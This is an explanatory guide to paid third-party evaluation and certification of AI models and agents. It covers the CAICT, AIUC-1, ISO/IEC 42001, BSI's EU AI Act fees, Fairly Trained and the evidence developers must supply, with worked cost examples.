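# Paid third-party evaluation and certification of AI models: stages, required inputs and timelines

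## What paid evaluation and certification of an AI model are

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, an outside body tests or examines an AI system and reports what it finds. The developer, meaning the company that submits its model or a product built on a model, usually requests and pays for the work. In certification, an independent body also states in writing that the system meets a published set of requirements. Certifiers did this for medical devices and smart-card chips long before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. Its methods suit products that stay the same after testing, so they are a poor fit for software that a developer can retrain or reconfigure in a day.

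China's main evaluator of AI models is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of an AI safety institute. Its 2026 safety round is a batch evaluation, in which developers register and CAICT tests all the entrants in the same period. The tests are scheduled for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

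AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which are products that use a model to take actions as well as answer questions. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. The European Union relies on notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to carry out assessments required by EU law. Under the EU AI Act, they are to examine some biometric systems and some AI inside regulated products. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, get looser scrutiny. Outside testers look for dangerous abilities before release and write up their findings, but they don't issue a certificate. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the British and American AI safety institutes evaluate some systems. The American institute signed agreements for such work with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

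### Reports, grades, audits and certificates

An evaluation report records how an evaluator tested a system and what happened. For example, ChinAI reports that CAICT and the company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. The reader of the report has to decide whether 6% is tolerable, which depends on who will use the model and for what.

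A graded result places the system on a scale. In July 2025, CAICT sorted 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu into four risk levels: one "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. Unlike a bare measurement, a grade depends on someone's judgement about where each level begins and ends. A grade doesn't have to include a pass mark, so a buyer may still have to decide whether "medium risk" is acceptable.

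ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard international vocabulary numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements that were fixed beforehand. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics by a set procedure. An auditor may use test results as evidence alongside policies, logs and contracts, and some audits involve very little testing.

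An evaluation can end with a statement called a certificate. ISO/IEC define certification as attestation by a third party, and attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the requirements have been met. They add that this statement alone gives no contractual or legal guarantee.

A pass or fail in a test report applies only to the items tested, whereas a certificate can cover the whole object, including parts that nobody sampled, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification schemes. Extending a result in this way is fairly safe for a factory making identical valves, but much less so for an AI agent, whose behaviour can change with a different model version, a new tool or a changed instruction. The usefulness of a certificate therefore depends on its scope, which is the exact model version, settings, tools and uses that the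 result covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers that if the scope is something vague like "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what they use.

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether a model was certified or only evaluated. ISO/IEC count reports, letters, labels and website listings among the forms a statement of conformity can take, and an evaluator can title a record of a test score "certificate". A reader learns more from which requirements applied and who decided that the system met them.

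### Who takes part

The evaluator is the outside body that tests the model or examines the evidence about it. The certification body decides whether the requirements are met and issues the certificate. One organisation may do both jobs, or separate organisations may divide them. For AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests and a separate audit firm examines the evidence. Schellman, the first such firm, says it acts only as an independent assessor and does no advisory work.

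ISO/IEC defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object being assessed as a user. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, even if it is a separate company, and a first party's statement is called a "declaration", never a certificate. A customer that tests a model before buying it is a second party. Because the definition of a third party is based on control rather than payment, a paid evaluator can qualify and still have conflicts of interest.

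An accreditation body may formally recognise a certification body as competent, impartial and consistent. Typical accreditation bodies are ANAB in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and UKAS in the United Kingdom, according to the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a collaboration between the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. ISO, the international standards organisation, is neither an accreditation body nor a certification body. Its *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from some other body.

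AIUC-1 departs from the usual pattern because AIUC accredits the auditors of its own scheme. ISO/IEC definitions allow this, since an accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner, but the buyer loses an outside check. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" also rests on AIUC's own authority.

The last party is whoever relies on the result, typically a corporate buyer, an insurer or a regulator. They may never have met the evaluator, and they use the scope to determine whether the result applies to their case.

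### A model, a product or a company

An assessor can examine a model, a product or agent built on one, or the company's management system, and a certificate for one does not cover the others. The British standards company BSI sells all of these separately. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* is a technical test of a language model as the customer has adapted it. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines adversarial testing with an audit of an agent. BSI also certifies management systems. It advertises three accreditations on the page for its language-model test, but they are for management-system certification, and BSI names none for the test itself.

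CAICT's work covers platforms as well as models. The 15 graded entries of July 2025 were models, but in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register platforms for AI marketing and customer service through an online form by 30 June.

The management-system standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work, including whether it assesses and treats risks, whether it studies the impact of its systems, and how it handles data. Japan AISI's *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), a report from the conformity assessment working group of the Japanese government's AI safety institute, places it in the same family as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a factory has an orderly way of managing quality, not that anyone has inspected its products. ISO/IEC 42001 is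 the certificate most likely to mislead a newcomer because it likewise covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not the AI model itself.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether the company has a working process for finding and handling AI risks, and can reach a favourable conclusion without measuring how often a particular model invents facts or helps with a cyberattack. The company could release a new model a month later and the certificate would still be valid, because it covers the process behind the release. Japan AISI concludes that management-system certification alone cannot show that an organisation has achieved adequate AI governance. It also doubts that one-off assessments, done separately for organisations, products and people, can keep up with systems that continue to change.

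ISO/IEC 42007, a standard for AI systems themselves, is in preparation. Japan AISI describes it as a high-level framework that assessors are unlikely to apply directly, and expects them to combine it with more specific standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 still has value, because a good test result for one version gives little assurance if the company has no procedure for checking the next. Zeltser recommends that buyers of certified agents look for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Schellman also presents the two as complementary, though it sells audits for both.

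### The sequence from registration to surveillance

The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary divides any assessment into functions, which provide a common basis for comparing schemes that use different terms. The *Conformity assessment guideline* for the EU AI Act, from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), lists the 2004 edition among its technical references. The table builds on the short definitions of most of the terms in CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*.

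| ISO/IEC term | What happens | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The parties plan the work, fix the scope and requirements, and choose samples | Registration and scoping |
| Determination | The evaluator gathers evidence by testing, auditing or inspecting | Testing, or the audit |
| Review | Qualified people check that the evidence is suitable and sufficient | Expert review |
| Decision | The responsible body concludes that the requirements are met, or that they are not | Pass or fail |
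| Attestation | That body issues a statement of conformity | Issuing the certificate |
| Surveillance | Assessors repeat some of the work to see whether the statement still holds | Retests and follow-up audits |

The word "evaluation" has two meanings in this scheme. In ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, it covers only selection and determination, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Evaluation* records. In ordinary AI usage, a "CAICT evaluation" can mean the whole route from registration to certificate. AI developers more often use the wider sense, but an auditor may well mean the narrower one.

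Some schemes stop after determination and deliver the results, with or without a verdict on the items tested. Where a scheme issues a certificate, the 2025 ISO/IEC draft treats the decision as the defining activity, since all earlier steps prepare for it. The draft allows one person to review the evidence and make the decision at the same time, so a scheme whose rules mention both review and decision does not necessarily involve two people. A finding that a requirement is not met is called a nonconformity, and the developer must correct it.

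A certification scheme can let a certificate expire and then assess again from the start, or it can keep the certificate valid by repeating some checks at intervals, which is called surveillance. ISO/IEC mention objects that may change significantly over time as a reason for surveillance, and AI agents fit that description well. AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits. EU law also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. If the system is designed to go on learning, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

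If the rules for these steps leave much to the assessor, two certificates with the same name may rest on quite different work. Very detailed rules make certificates comparable, but they fit fewer products and can make the scheme slower to improve. AIUC-1 is loose on at least one central point, because it does not define "AI agent" and the vendor decides which agent to put forward.

### Why developers pay

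Legal duty is the most obvious reason to pay for an outside evaluation, but for now it is a smaller one than the attention to the EU AI Act might suggest. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rule as it stood before an amendment in July 2026. The developer of a high-risk biometric system may do its own assessment if it has fully applied either the harmonised standards (technical standards the EU recognises for this purpose) or equivalent common specifications. If it has not, or if neither exists, it must go to a notified body. For the other uses on the Act's main high-risk list, such as credit scoring, the developer always does its own assessment. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body.

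The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late national assessment frameworks. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing when the rules take effect, more developers of these systems will need a notified body, because they can assess their own systems only if there is a standard or specification to apply.

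Most of the current demand therefore comes from customers. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 is that buyers ask for it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives commercial incentives as a likely reason companies take part in CAICT's tests, since they can show their scores to potential customers. Both are informed judgements made without a survey of developers. In 2024 the Certification Working Group still found demand for AI certification limited, and urged governments and private organisations with large procurement budgets to create more.

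Marketing is hard to separate from procurement as a reason for certification, but it is a distinct motive because a certificate is worth more to a company when its competitors lack one. When Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026, it used the headline to present itself as the first platform in its category to hold one. Such a press release is good evidence of why the company wanted the certificate, but it tells readers very little about how the company's AI agents behave.

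Insurance is the newest reason to seek certification. AIUC offers liability cover to AI vendors and their customers alongside its standard and audits (Insurance Journal, 2025). The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained a policy for its agents based on its AIUC-1 certification, which involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. A customer who suffers a loss cannot claim on a certificate, because it carries no legal guarantee, but an insurance policy may pay.

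A developer that mainly wants a comparable score can also use the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs submitted models on hidden data and publishes the scores, and NIST (2026) mentions no fee. The programme opened in July 2026 with three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* states that a result should not be treated as an endorsement of any product.

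## Registration, scope and price

Developers enter a paid evaluation either by joining a batch, as in CAICT's rounds, or by making a rolling application, as with BSI and the auditors for AIUC-1. They can submit a rolling application at any time, and the evaluator schedules each one individually. In a batch, the evaluator has normally chosen the tests before anyone registers. A rolling applicant must first agree a scope with the evaluator, and that scope determines most of the price.

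### Registering for a CAICT batch

CAICT's 2026 safety round, with tests in June and July, began with an open call to Chinese companies to register their models. ChinAI lists five categories of test: the internal safety of AI, AI platforms, AI applications, the use of AI for security work, and AI infrastructure. The tests cover subjects as different as the safety of models that write code, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, and the safety of AI smartphones. Another test, which CAICT files under infrastructure, measures how autonomously an AI system writes code. Two companies could therefore both hold a certificate from the round after taking completely different tests.

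The announcement had few other details, according to ChinAI, which reports neither a fee nor a closing date for registration.

CTTL Terminal Labs, a laboratory inside CAICT, runs CAICT's evaluation of AI marketing and customer-service platforms. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese industrial-security engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, lists the launch among the news of 18 to 23 May. Registration closed on 30 June, so companies had about six weeks to register.

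To register, a company scanned a QR code and filled in an online form, or contacted a named member of staff. CAICT invited organisations that had already built a suitable platform, and it interpreted "suitable" generously: chatbots, automated outbound calling, call-centre software, tools that check the quality of service calls, and knowledge bases all qualified. The evaluation applies a standard numbered T/CCSA 737-2025, which a joint working group of the China Communications Standards Association and the China Advertising Association wrote. CAICT planned to concentrate on six parts of it:

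- technical architecture and service processes
- intelligent platform functions
- recommendations and marketing guidance
- contact-centre functions
- interfaces
- data security

A developer can compare its platform with these headings before it registers. Five of the six are mainly about what the platform can do, and only data security is plainly about protection, so the result would not give a buyer enough evidence that the platform's agents resist manipulation. The call doesn't state a fee, test dates or a date for the results.

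Batches make results easier to compare because every entrant in a category faces the same tests in the same few weeks. But the evaluator's schedule may not fit the developer's. A company that plans to release a model in August has to enter its older model in June or wait for another round. CAICT describes both of these rounds as first batches, which suggests that more will follow, but neither call gives a date for the next one. An entrant may also have replaced its submitted version by the time CAICT publishes the results.

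Before registering, a developer that enters for publicity also needs to check whether the published results will name it. The 2026 call promises publication, but ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of the results in its November 2025 report on earlier safety tests.

### Applying at any time

A rolling application usually starts with a form and an initial review. The evaluator needs to know what the system is, how many sites and people are involved in building it, and which certificates the developer already holds. It also has to decide whether it is competent to assess that kind of system. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list for assessments under the EU AI Act, includes a separate fee for this stage, which BSI charges up front and keeps even if the application fails.

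The auditor then estimates how much work the assessment will take. BSI sets the number of assessment days during the application phase, in half-day steps, and multiplies it by a daily rate. Schellman converts the details of a proposed scope into auditor weeks based on its experience, which includes more than 1,500 examinations of service companies' controls and more than 400 ISO certification projects a year. Work on AI agents is harder to estimate this way because the AIUC-1 standard dates only from 2025 and no auditor has a long record of such jobs.

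The developer then signs a contract and waits for a place in the assessors' schedule. BSI offers a more expensive "dedicated" review for customers who want a predictable schedule, which implies that the standard service is less predictable. Its tariff lists no waiting time for either.

AIUC-1 certification follows roughly the same process, but more of the scoping happens after the engagement begins. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes an initial consultation followed by a kickoff phase, in which the auditor and the developer define the product, identify the people responsible, review the system's architecture and agree what evidence the audit will need. This phase gives the developer a defined scope, a project plan and a first list of gaps. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent, adds that the parties also configure the test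 environment at this point. If the kickoff reveals a second agent or an overlooked tool, the original quotation may no longer cover the work, so the developer may want to ask beforehand whether the price would change.

Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for help with AIUC-1, reported only one accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba now has provisional accreditation, and BSI sells the audit of operational controls. More auditors should shorten queues, but none of the three gives a queue length in its service description.

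According to Cabahu, the impartiality rules prevent an AIUC-1 auditor from also helping the developer prepare, so a developer that wants help needs a second firm. Cabahu offers to look for gaps, assemble evidence and draft the scoping document before the auditor arrives.

### Fixing the scope

The scope has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the result applies to a given system. For an AI agent, six items matter most.

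| Item | What the scope should record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, including any model bought from a supplier | A supplier can change the model while the product keeps its name |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the developer gives the model | A few changed lines can alter what the agent agrees to do |
| Tools and data | What the agent can read, what it can change, and with whose permission | An agent that can pay refunds can do harm that a read-only agent cannot |
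| Languages | Each language in which the evaluator ran tests | A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language |
| Intended use | Who will use the system, and for what | An error rate that is tolerable in a shopping assistant may not be in a clinic |
| Standard | Its name, its version and any optional parts included | Two versions of one standard may contain different requirements |

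AIUC-1 gives the vendor wide discretion over scope. The vendor chooses the agent, tools, data flows and deployment context, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) recommends that a company with several agents start with the riskiest ones, which make the most decisions alone, handle the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if they failed. This is sensible for a company that wants to learn about its risks, but one that mainly wants a badge for its website has a reason to submit its simplest agent, which will probably have fewer problems to fix.

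Suppose a software company sells a customer-service agent that can look up orders and, if the buyer turns the feature on, issue refunds. The company submits the agent for testing in English with refunds turned off, and the agent does well. If the scope records those settings, a retailer that plans to use the agent in Spanish with refunds turned on can see that the testers didn't try to trick it into paying out money. The certificate is accurate but too narrow to help this retailer much.

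Now suppose the scope reads only "the customer-service agent". The evaluator ran the same tests, but the retailer can't tell what they left out and could reasonably assume they covered refunds. This is the worse of the two cases, because a buyer needs to know where a narrow scope ends to make up for it by requesting more tests or running its own.

Real scopes often fall in between. The automation company UiPath obtained an AIUC-1 certificate, and IT Brief UK gives its scope as three products: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents, and Autopilot. A customer can tell from this which products the evaluation included, but not which model versions, connected tools or languages, so a careful buyer would look for these in the full audit report. Fin likewise advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge, and notes that AIUC-1 certificates typically cover specific products, not the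 whole company.

Cabahu counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. The scoping document records which optional controls the audit will include, so one certified agent may have met many more controls than another. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so certificates issued in January and October may be based on different versions.

Sometimes the standard shows that an assessment covered something other than what its name suggests. In May 2026, Digital Today reported that South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) had certified the AI governance system of the Gyeonggi provincial government under its AI trust certification (CAT) scheme, the first award in the scheme's governance category. TTA applied ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The certificate therefore covers how the province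 organises and supervises its use of AI, with the governor as the person finally responsible, although the name "AI trust certification" might suggest a test of a model.

BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems under the EU AI Act, in July 2026. BSI says the standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities treat a developer that follows it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence otherwise. A developer that applied before July could not have named the published standard in its scope, and may now want to add it.

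A very detailed scope goes out of date quickly. If the certificate names one model version, the developer needs a new or at least amended certificate when it moves to the next version. BSI charges €1,088 each time it reissues a certificate, for example after a change of scope, and €545 an hour if the change takes more than two hours. It would presumably charge for any new testing on top, at the daily rates. Even developers with nothing to hide therefore have a financial reason to prefer a loosely worded scope.

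### What BSI charges under the EU AI Act

BSI's tariff is unusually open for this market, but BSI may not yet be able to sell the services listed. When it issued the tariff in October 2025, BSI was still "working towards designation" as a notified body for the AI Act. That edition, marked as revision 1, appears to be the current one.

In March 2026, BSI announced that it had received a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie (BSI, 2026). It covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits.

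A company can act as a notified body only after a national authority has designated it and notified the European Commission and the other member states; accreditation alone is not enough. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that only notified bodies may carry out these assessments under the Act. BSI's tariff and the web page that offers it, *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities*, both state that BSI is working towards designation but is not operating as an AI notified body. A developer can use the prices for budgeting but should confirm BSI's current status before paying a non-refundable application fee.

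The tariff follows the procedure in Annex VII of the Act, which has two main parts. Assessors examine the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its AI systems. They also examine the technical documentation of the particular system and, where necessary, its datasets and models. BSI charges for the two at different rates:

| Charge | Price |
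|---|---|
| Application fee | €6,535 in the lowest band, for up to 10 sites, rising to €10,890 in the highest |
| Application fee for existing BSI Regulatory Services clients | €3,265 |
| Quality management system | €2,390 a day |
| Documentation, datasets and models, standard | €4,356 a day, with a minimum of 3 days |
| Documentation, datasets and models, dedicated | €10,925 a day, with a minimum of 3 days |
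| Annual management fee | €2,720 with 5 hours of support, up to €9,630 with 20 hours |
| Transfer of a certificate to or from BSI | €4,353 |

The annual fee covers maintaining the certificate and the audit schedule, as well as BSI's own accreditation and designation. Extra support costs €545 an hour. Eight hours of support nearly equals the standard daily rate for documentation review, so BSI seems to charge the same for a specialist's time whether they are reviewing a file or answering a client's question.

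BSI takes 20% off every fee for micro-businesses, 15% for small companies and 10% for medium-sized ones, and the discount continues in later years. A start-up declares the size it expects to reach and gets the discount for that size.

BSI normally assesses the quality system partly on site and partly remotely. A client that insists on a fully on-site assessment pays an extra €240 for each day affected.

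### A worked price

The tariff can't give the total price of an assessment, because BSI sets the number of days only after seeing an application. The example below assumes a developer that has one site, pays the lowest annual fee for a full year, and needs 5 days of work on its quality system and 8 days on its documentation and models. These day counts are illustrative and do not come from BSI.

| Item | Standard review | Dedicated review |
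|---|---|---|
| Application fee | €6,535 | €6,535 |
| Quality system, 5 days at €2,390 | €11,950 | €11,950 |
| Documentation and models, 8 days | €34,848 | €87,400 |
| Annual management fee | €2,720 | €2,720 |
| **Total before discount** | **€56,053** | **€108,605** |
| Total for a medium-sized company | €50,448 | €97,745 |
| Total for a small company | €47,645 | €92,314 |
| Total for a micro-business | €44,842 | €86,884 |

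The dedicated review costs €52,552 more for the same number of days. BSI says its advantages are efficiency and predictable planning, so the developer is mainly paying to know when the work will happen. That could be worthwhile if a delayed launch would cost more than the extra fee. The tariff doesn't include a guaranteed completion date, so a developer considering the dedicated rate would want one in the contract.

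Documentation and models account for 62% of the total in the standard review, so an error in the number of days estimated for them affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. The total would be €34,273 with the minimum of 3 days and €73,477 with 12 days. An existing client's discount on the application fee saves only €3,270.

The estimate is also uncertain. BSI fixes the duration during the application phase, but one of the factors it lists is how much extra evidence it has to request during the assessment, which can't be known in advance. The tariff doesn't cover who pays if the work overruns, so this is worth settling before signing. The risk of an overrun also gives developers a reason to submit complete documents the first time.

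The first bill may be slightly lower than the table shows, because BSI charges the annual fee only for the part of the year remaining after it issues the certificate. For a certificate issued at the start of July, the first annual fee would be about €1,360. But the tariff has no lines for tax, travel or follow-up audits, and it does not include the developer's staff time or the fees of any consultant who helps prepare the file.

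### Fees in other schemes

The engineering association IEEE publishes prices for CertifAIEd, its AI ethics scheme. A company pays $499 a year to list an assessed product in IEEE's registry. It pays a one-time fee of $2,999, minus the listing fee, to upgrade the product to full certification. The assessor needs an annual licence, which costs $999 for a new lead assessor.

These fees don't cover the same work as BSI's. The scheme relies on individual assessors, who pass two courses and obtain a licence, then perform the assessment and submit it to the registry on the company's behalf. The $499 covers the listing. IEEE gives no price for the assessor's time, so the company presumably has to negotiate that separately. A listing is also weaker than a certificate, since IEEE describes it as the outcome of a basic review that does not meet the requirements for certification. The $2,999 is a certification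 fee, while the €56,053 pays for several days of expert work.

No comparable public price list for AIUC-1 is easy to find. Schellman and Sensiba both describe the audit in some detail without giving a price, and Sensiba asks companies to book a consultation. Cabahu also prices its preparation work by private offer. A developer requesting a quote should check whether the price includes AIUC's technical tests and quarterly retests as well as the auditor's work.

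CAICT's call for customer-service platforms mentions no fee, and neither does ChinAI's account of the safety round, but CAICT may still charge one and tell companies the price once they register. A public fee schedule for TTA's CAT certificate is also hard to find. To compare prices, a developer has to ask each provider for a quote, and the quotes will be comparable only if every provider receives the same description of the model, its tools and its intended use.

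## What the developer must supply

A developer can get a quotation by submitting a short description of its system, but it must supply evidence for the assessment. Evaluators usually ask first for details of the company and product, then for documents and records, and last for access to the system and the people who built it. The amount required varies by scheme. Fairly Trained, which certifies that a developer has the rights to its training data, reviews a written submission, whereas an AIUC-1 audit also covers code and logs.

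### Company and product details

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that needs a notified body submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the particular AI system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lists what each must contain. Both include the developer's name and address and a written declaration that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. The declaration makes it harder for a developer to apply to several bodies and choose the most lenient one.

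The quality-system application must also list every AI system under that quality system, with the technical documentation for each. A company with six such products would need six files ready, even if it plans to launch only one soon. The approval covers only the listed systems. After approval, the developer must report any intended change to the list, and the notified body decides whether to reassess.

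### Which systems need a notified body

Many developers will never file these applications, because the Act requires a notified body only for biometric systems whose developers haven't fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (from 2 December 2027) and for AI in some regulated products (from 2 August 2028).

A developer that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them, according to the European Commission's text of Article 43. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

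Under the European Union's amendment of July 2026, developers apply to the Commission when certain systems built on their own general-purpose models need outside assessment. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which the developer still pays directly.

Notified bodies that already assess a regulated product can also examine its AI, if the authorities have checked that they are competent to do so. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still use this option, but only if it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Machinery is no longer in this group of products, and the Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

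### The technical file

The technical documentation, often called the technical file, is the main document a notified body reads. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out its minimum contents under nine headings. For a system that recognises banned supporters at stadium gates, the file starts with a general description covering the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, the hardware it runs on, and the instructions for the stadium's staff.

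The second heading, development, is the longest. The company must explain its design choices and the assumptions behind them, the system's architecture, its cybersecurity measures and how people can oversee the system. If it started from another firm's face-recognition model, it must explain how it used or changed that model. It also describes where the training images came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. Finally, it supplies its test logs and all its test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An assessor can use the date to help check that a test used the version now on offer, and can direct questions about the test to the person who signed the report.

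The other seven headings cover performance and limitations, the choice of metrics, risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied, the developer's formal declaration that the system complies, and monitoring after sale. The performance figures must include accuracy for each group of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. An overall accuracy of 99% would hide a serious problem if the system wrongly stopped older men far more often than other visitors. If the breakdown is missing, the notified body can require the developer to supply it.

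A developer that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Some of these standards are late, so early applicants may have to write longer files, and assessors will have more to judge for themselves.

The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to create a simplified form for small and medium-sized companies and for those that have just outgrown that category. Notified bodies must accept the form, but it still has to cover everything in Annex IV, so it should save more time on writing than on testing.

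A developer that bought its model may not have all this information. Under the amended Act, it must agree in writing with its supplier what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide, and breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The duty does not cover suppliers of free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. A company can also avoid having to help others turn its AI system into a high-risk one by clearly stating that nobody may change it in that way. Developers may want to check for such a clause before building a product on someone else's system.

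### Datasets, further tests and the model itself

A complete file doesn't always settle the matter. Annex VII lets the notified body ask for more, with stricter conditions for the most sensitive material:

1. **Datasets.** Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as its task requires. The developer can provide this remotely, with security safeguards.
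2. **Further evidence and tests.** The notified body can tell the developer to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests itself.
3. **The model.** The notified body can request the trained model and its relevant parameters only with stated reasons, and only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

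In the stadium example, an assessor who suspected that the training data had too few older men could first look at the images. A new test on older visitors would then show how much the shortage mattered. The assessor would need the model itself only if both steps were inconclusive, so a developer that wants to keep its weights private has a good reason to supply convincing tests.

Datasets can also be difficult to share because they often contain personal data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects assessors to have access to manufacturers' datasets in ways that comply with EU data protection law, and to use independent datasets for additional tests if necessary. Independent data makes a better check because a developer may have tuned its system, deliberately or not, to do well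 on its own test set.

If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A failure over training data is the most serious, because the developer must retrain the system before reapplying. Missing signatures and unclear descriptions are much easier to fix, so it makes sense for the developer to review its data records first.

### Evidence about training data

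Fairly Trained deals with a narrower question than a notified body does: did the developer have the right to use its training data? Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* accepts data from four sources:

- data that someone with the necessary rights provided for training under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

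A licence from a record label or a stock image library counts as consent, so the developer doesn't have to contact each musician or photographer. The same rules apply to any outside model in the product and to any model that generated synthetic training data. A music generator trained entirely on licensed songs would therefore fail if it used a language model trained on unlicensed books to write its lyrics.

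To apply for Fairly Trained certification, the developer fills in a short online form and then prepares a full written submission. The developer must have a robust process for checking that its data suppliers hold the rights they offer, and another for recording which data went into each training run. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. It charges a submission fee and an annual certification fee, both based on the developer's annual revenue.

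| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | $650 |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| $500,000 to $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

Because the developer pays the annual fee only if its submission succeeds, Fairly Trained earns $500 from rejecting a large company and $6,500 from approving one, which gives it a financial reason to approve. The published process has no step for inspecting the datasets or the model, so the certificate depends heavily on the developer's records being honest and complete. An inspection would be a stronger check but hard to do for $500.

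### Policies, code and logs

An auditor needs records from daily operation to check whether a company does what its documents describe. For AIUC-1, Sensiba collects operational, governance, legal and technical evidence before the agent undergoes adversarial testing.

The legal evidence includes terms of service, data processing agreements and privacy policies that specify how the company handles data. Aguardic, a vendor that has analysed which AIUC-1 controls a company can automate, counts these among 26 that need human work. For governance, *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists written plans for harmful outputs and for invented information that costs a customer money. Each plan needs an accountable owner. The company must also decide which changes to its AI system require approval, keep evidence of those approvals, and have a process for checking the supplier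 of its underlying model.

Sensiba says an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as technical evidence. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to approve any refund above €200. The auditor can look for that limit in the agent's configuration, then check a sample of large refunds in the logs for approvals. If the limit appears in the policy but not in the configuration, the company has not implemented the control.

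Logging is mandatory, and the company must show every 12 months that it meets this requirement. According to myctrl.tools, which reproduces the standard's controls, the typical evidence is a screenshot, which may show the code that records inputs and outputs, a configuration file, or sample log entries with times, inputs, outputs and user actions.

A screenshot is fairly weak evidence because it shows one screen at one moment, and the company chose what to capture. Sensiba's description suggests a more thorough review, so the depth of reviews may vary between auditors. A buyer could check in the audit report whether the auditor or the company chose the log samples.

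When evidence is missing, the company must supply it before technical testing begins. According to Schellman, AIUC's own team helps the company fix its gaps and develop whatever is missing. This raises a question about independence, because AIUC also tests the agent, accredits the audit firm and issues the certificate.

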